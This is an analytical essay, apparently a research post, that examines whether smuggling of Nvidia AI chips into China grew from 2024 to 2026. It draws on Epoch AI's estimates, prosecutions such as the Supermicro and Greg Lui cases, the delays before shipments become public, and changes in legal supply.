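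This concern applies to the part of Epoch AI's model that starts from known diversions. In the other part, the resale model, growth depends heavily on one newspaper investigation. The middle of the range for the number of vendors falls from about 75 to about 63, and the range for ordinary sales per vendor is the same in both years. But after the *Financial Times* found a very large seller, Epoch AI set a higher sales limit for April to July 2025. By a rough calculation, this doubles average sales in those months and adds about a quarter to the year's total. If a seller of that size operated in 2024 and no reporter found it, the estimate for 2024 is too low and the growth is exaggerated.

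Epoch AI also estimates that nearly twice as many chips were smuggled in the last quarter of 2024 as in the first. This rise results from an assumption, because Epoch AI divided the year's total among the quarters in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier.

The intervals for the two years overlap substantially. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, Epoch AI's figures imply a 73 percent chance that the number of chips rose and a 91 percent chance that capacity did. Errors common to both years would partly cancel, which would raise both chances. But these calculations assume a constant detection rate, so better detection could still explain the rise.

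### What changed in the looking

The table lists the main changes in enforcement and reporting, and the shipments that each could bring to light.

| Change | Date | Shipments it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| American newspapers interview vendors in China | July and August 2024 | Chips on sale in 2024 |
| Malaysia requires permits for American AI chips | July 2025 | Those after the rule took effect |
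| *Financial Times* investigates the resale market | July 2025 | Mostly April to July 2025 |
| US investigators announce Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | Earlier shipments by one network |
| US export-control agency gets 23 percent more money | 2026 | Any year, after a delay |
| Taiwanese prosecutors investigate server sales | From spring 2026 | Probably late 2025 and 2026 |
| Malaysian customs officers seize servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport | June and October 2026 | 2026 only |
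| Bloomberg searches Chinese loan filings | November 2026 | Any hardware that a borrower pledged |

A satellite pass records only the ships present at that moment, but an investigator searching a company's records can find shipments from three years earlier. Extra investigators hired in 2026 can therefore raise the counts for 2024 and 2025 as well. They distort a comparison of shipment years only if they find more from one year than from another. The *Financial Times* investigation distorted the comparison because it concentrated on a few months of 2025.

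Official effort, as far as outsiders can measure it, grew modestly from 2024 to 2025. American end-use checks rose by perhaps 16 percent on a like-for-like basis, and the budget increase came only in 2026. This growth is well below the two-thirds improvement in detection that would explain the apparent rise in smuggled chips. However, the checks cover all kinds of exports, so they are a poor measure of the effort spent on chips.

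Court cases are too few to show a trend by themselves. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* counts roughly six American smuggling cases, including Operation Gatekeeper, which involved alleged shipments worth $160 million.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, detained a senior Nvidia manager on July 28, 2026, according to ServerNews' *На Тайване задержали сотрудника NVIDIA в ходе расследования контрабанды ИИ-чипов в Китай* (2026). China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that they charged nine people the following month over a scheme involving 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. GZERO Media gives 74, worth about $40 million. The higher figure may include servers that never reached China. B300 servers went on sale only in 2025, so this case probably concerns more recent shipments than the American cases do.

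American scrutiny increased again in late 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*, prosecutors treated Nvidia as a witness and wanted information from it about Supermicro servers and Megaspeed. The subpoenas may lead to new cases in 2027 or later, which would concern shipments that have already taken place.

### Shipments from 2024 in the charges of 2026

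The Supermicro case shows how long the delay can be. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian front company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. In August 2025, the manufacturer audited the company's warehouse, where the defendants had allegedly set out dummy servers. They allegedly reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, which 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸* dates to December.

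Federal agents made the arrests on March 19, 2026 (Fortune, 2026). An analyst who counted cases in February 2026 would have missed the largest one on record, even though its best-documented shipments had taken place ten months earlier.

One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice (The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The third defendant is a fugitive. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that servers went to China illegally, but it doesn't establish how much of the $2.5 billion in servers did.

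The delay was longer in a later case. On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors allege, but have not proven, that he shipped them through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). One purchase order, for 27 servers with H100 chips, dates from January 2024 (Hindustan Times, *Greg Lui DOJ charges*), 33 months before it became public.

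If each of the 27 servers held eight chips, the servers cost about $35,000 per chip, and $300 million would have bought about 8,500 chips. Epoch AI's April 2026 list doesn't include this case. Without its two largest entries, the list totals about 30,000 H100-equivalents, so including the case would raise that total by more than a quarter, with the whole increase falling in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 would not necessarily rise, because it already allows for undiscovered smuggling.

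The table shows how such delays lower the counts for recent years. It assumes that 20 shipments from each year will eventually become public, with a fifth of them public after one year, half after two and four-fifths after three.

| Year of shipment | Average time since shipment | Share public by December 2026 | Count so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.5 years | 65% | 13 |
| 2025 | 1.5 years | 35% | 7 |
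| 2026 | 0.5 years | 10% | 2 |

The number of shipments is the same every year, but the number known publicly falls from 13 to 2. An analyst who knew what share of each year's shipments was already public could divide by it and get 20 for every year. In practice, the analyst has to estimate those shares from past delays, and the delays in public cases are misleadingly short because a 2025 shipment with a three-year delay isn't in the data yet. The analyst would therefore overestimate the shares and still conclude that smuggling had declined.

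News reports can arrive just as late. In November 2026, Bloomberg found 193 servers with restricted Nvidia chips in the loan filings of a Shanghai company founded by Alice Huang, who also founded Megaspeed. ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР* lists 22 Dell servers first sold to the Singaporean cloud company Aperia, 52 servers from Supermicro and 119 from Gigabyte, and puts their total value at about $73 million.

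Accounts of the report disagree on when the company pledged the servers. El Financiero's *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China* (2026) gives January 2025, and ServerNews gives January 2026. The servers count toward shipments from 2024 or earlier if the pledge was made in January 2025, but many of them may have arrived in 2025 if it was made a year later. Either way, hardly any of them could have been shipped in 2026, even though the story broke that November.

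These servers may also be in the estimates already. Epoch AI lists about 10,000 chips for Aperia, which could include those in the 22 Dell servers. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) reports that Singapore police announced fraud charges against three Aperia companies in July 2026, over alleged false statements to server makers between November 2023 and February 2025. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty. The loan filings don't explain how the Shanghai company got the chips, and Supermicro says it never sold servers to the Chinese companies linked to the site.

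### What changed in the incentive to smuggle

The H20 restriction of April 2025 cut off a large legal supply of chips and gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to turn to smugglers. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips reached China illegally between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 24,000 chips. The incentive to smuggle seemed to weaken when the United States lifted the restriction in July, though China's own limits on H20 imports may have strengthened it again.

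In 2026, Chinese buyers gained a lawful alternative to smuggling when US officials approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026)). Few arrived before autumn. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in one quarter, which would be about 80,000 H200s at $30,000 each. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 works out to 120,000 smuggled H100-equivalents per quarter. That quarter's lawful sales could therefore have replaced up to two-thirds of the previous year's quarterly smuggling if buyers were content with H200s, though those who wanted Blackwells still had no lawful way to buy them.

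Chinese buyers evidently still want American chips, since GZERO Media reports that Chinese universities and research institutes were acquiring restricted ones as late as November 2026. Nvidia, however, argues that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers don't need smuggled chips, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

### From 2024 to 2025

Smuggled computing capacity very probably grew. The best evidence is the arrival of Blackwells. Nvidia barely sold any before the end of 2024, so smugglers could hardly have moved many that year. Epoch AI's even split for 2025 may overstate the share of Blackwells, since reporters probably pay more attention to the newest chips. But if only a quarter of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells, the average chip would still have been nearly 50 percent more powerful than in 2024. The number of smuggled chips would then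 have had to fall by about a third to keep capacity from growing, in a year when the H20 restriction pushed buyers toward smugglers.

Growth in the number of chips is less certain. Suppose that, by April 2026, a chip smuggled in 2025 was between half and one and a half times as likely to have been discovered as one smuggled in 2024. The lower limit allows for the shorter time in which to discover 2025 shipments, and the upper limit for extra investigators and reporters. If Epoch AI's medians respond to detection as case counts do, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.1 to 3.3, and capacity by a factor of 2 to 6. The detection limits are judgments, and the growth ranges leave out errors in the medians themselves. If detection improved by more than two-thirds, the medians don't show that the number of chips rose.

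Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the capacity on Epoch AI's list of the cases behind those medians. Nearly two-thirds of the rest comes from Aperia and three deals that reporters described in 2024, so without Supermicro and Megaspeed the list would show little sign of growth in 2025.

Prosecutors haven't divided the Supermicro purchases by year, but they say the scheme became more brazen over time. If the purchases outside the $510 million burst were spread evenly over the two years, the total would be about $1 billion in 2024 and $1.5 billion in 2025. The burst was probably around 16,000 chips in three weeks. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 works out to an average of about 10,000 chips every three weeks for all smugglers combined. However, buyers were stockpiling ahead of an American rule due in May 2025, so part of the burst may have been shipments brought forward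 from later in the year.

Trade statistics don't show whether smuggling grew either, because the published gap between Malaysian and Chinese records combines 2024 and 2025. Together, the H20 restriction, the delay in reporting and the Supermicro burst make it more likely than not that the number of smuggled chips rose, but there is no good evidence of how large any increase was.

### From 2025 to 2026

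For 2026, the evidence doesn't show whether smuggling rose or fell.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| More arrests and press reports in 2026 | More detection, since most of the dated shipments are from earlier years |
| 102 servers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport | Attempts continued, but there is no count from before the permit rule |
| Restricted chips in Chinese purchase records | Smuggling may have continued, though some chips could be old stock |
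| Rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai loan filing | At least one large system got through after late 2025 |
| Lawful H200 sales | Less smuggling of Hoppers, mainly in the autumn |
| Arrests in large smuggling schemes | Less smuggling, unless other networks took over the customers |

The loan filings could eventually provide a record over time that depends less on investigators, but so far they give only scattered examples. One is the rack that a borrower pledged in November 2026. Another is a Blackwell server that a different company described in loan documents in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. One item from each year isn't enough to tell which year had more smuggling, and Bloomberg had followed leads to a particular site.

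US officials have also changed their view. By October 2026, they believed that China had smuggled more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, the number that a group of planned data centers in western China could house, according to Engadget, citing Bloomberg. This is a running total with no dates, and it is below Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone. It is evidence that officials know more than before, but not that smuggling has grown.

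Bounds on the share of shipments detected don't yet show whether smuggling grew or shrank from 2025 to 2026. Suppose an analyst knows of half as many shipments from 2026 as from 2025, and believes that between 20 and 50 percent of 2025's shipments have been found but only 3 to 20 percent of 2026's. Smuggling could then have halved or grown eightfold. Epoch AI suggested in April 2026 that the breakup of several large operations might reduce the flow, and lawful H200 sales could have reduced it too. Other changes could have increased it. The chips on offer were more powerful than in 2025, and in November the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power while Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments. The last two changes came too late to affect most of the year.

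Better evidence will take time. A server shipped to China in January 2026 would first appear in an indictment in October 2028 if it took as long to become public as the Lui purchase order did.
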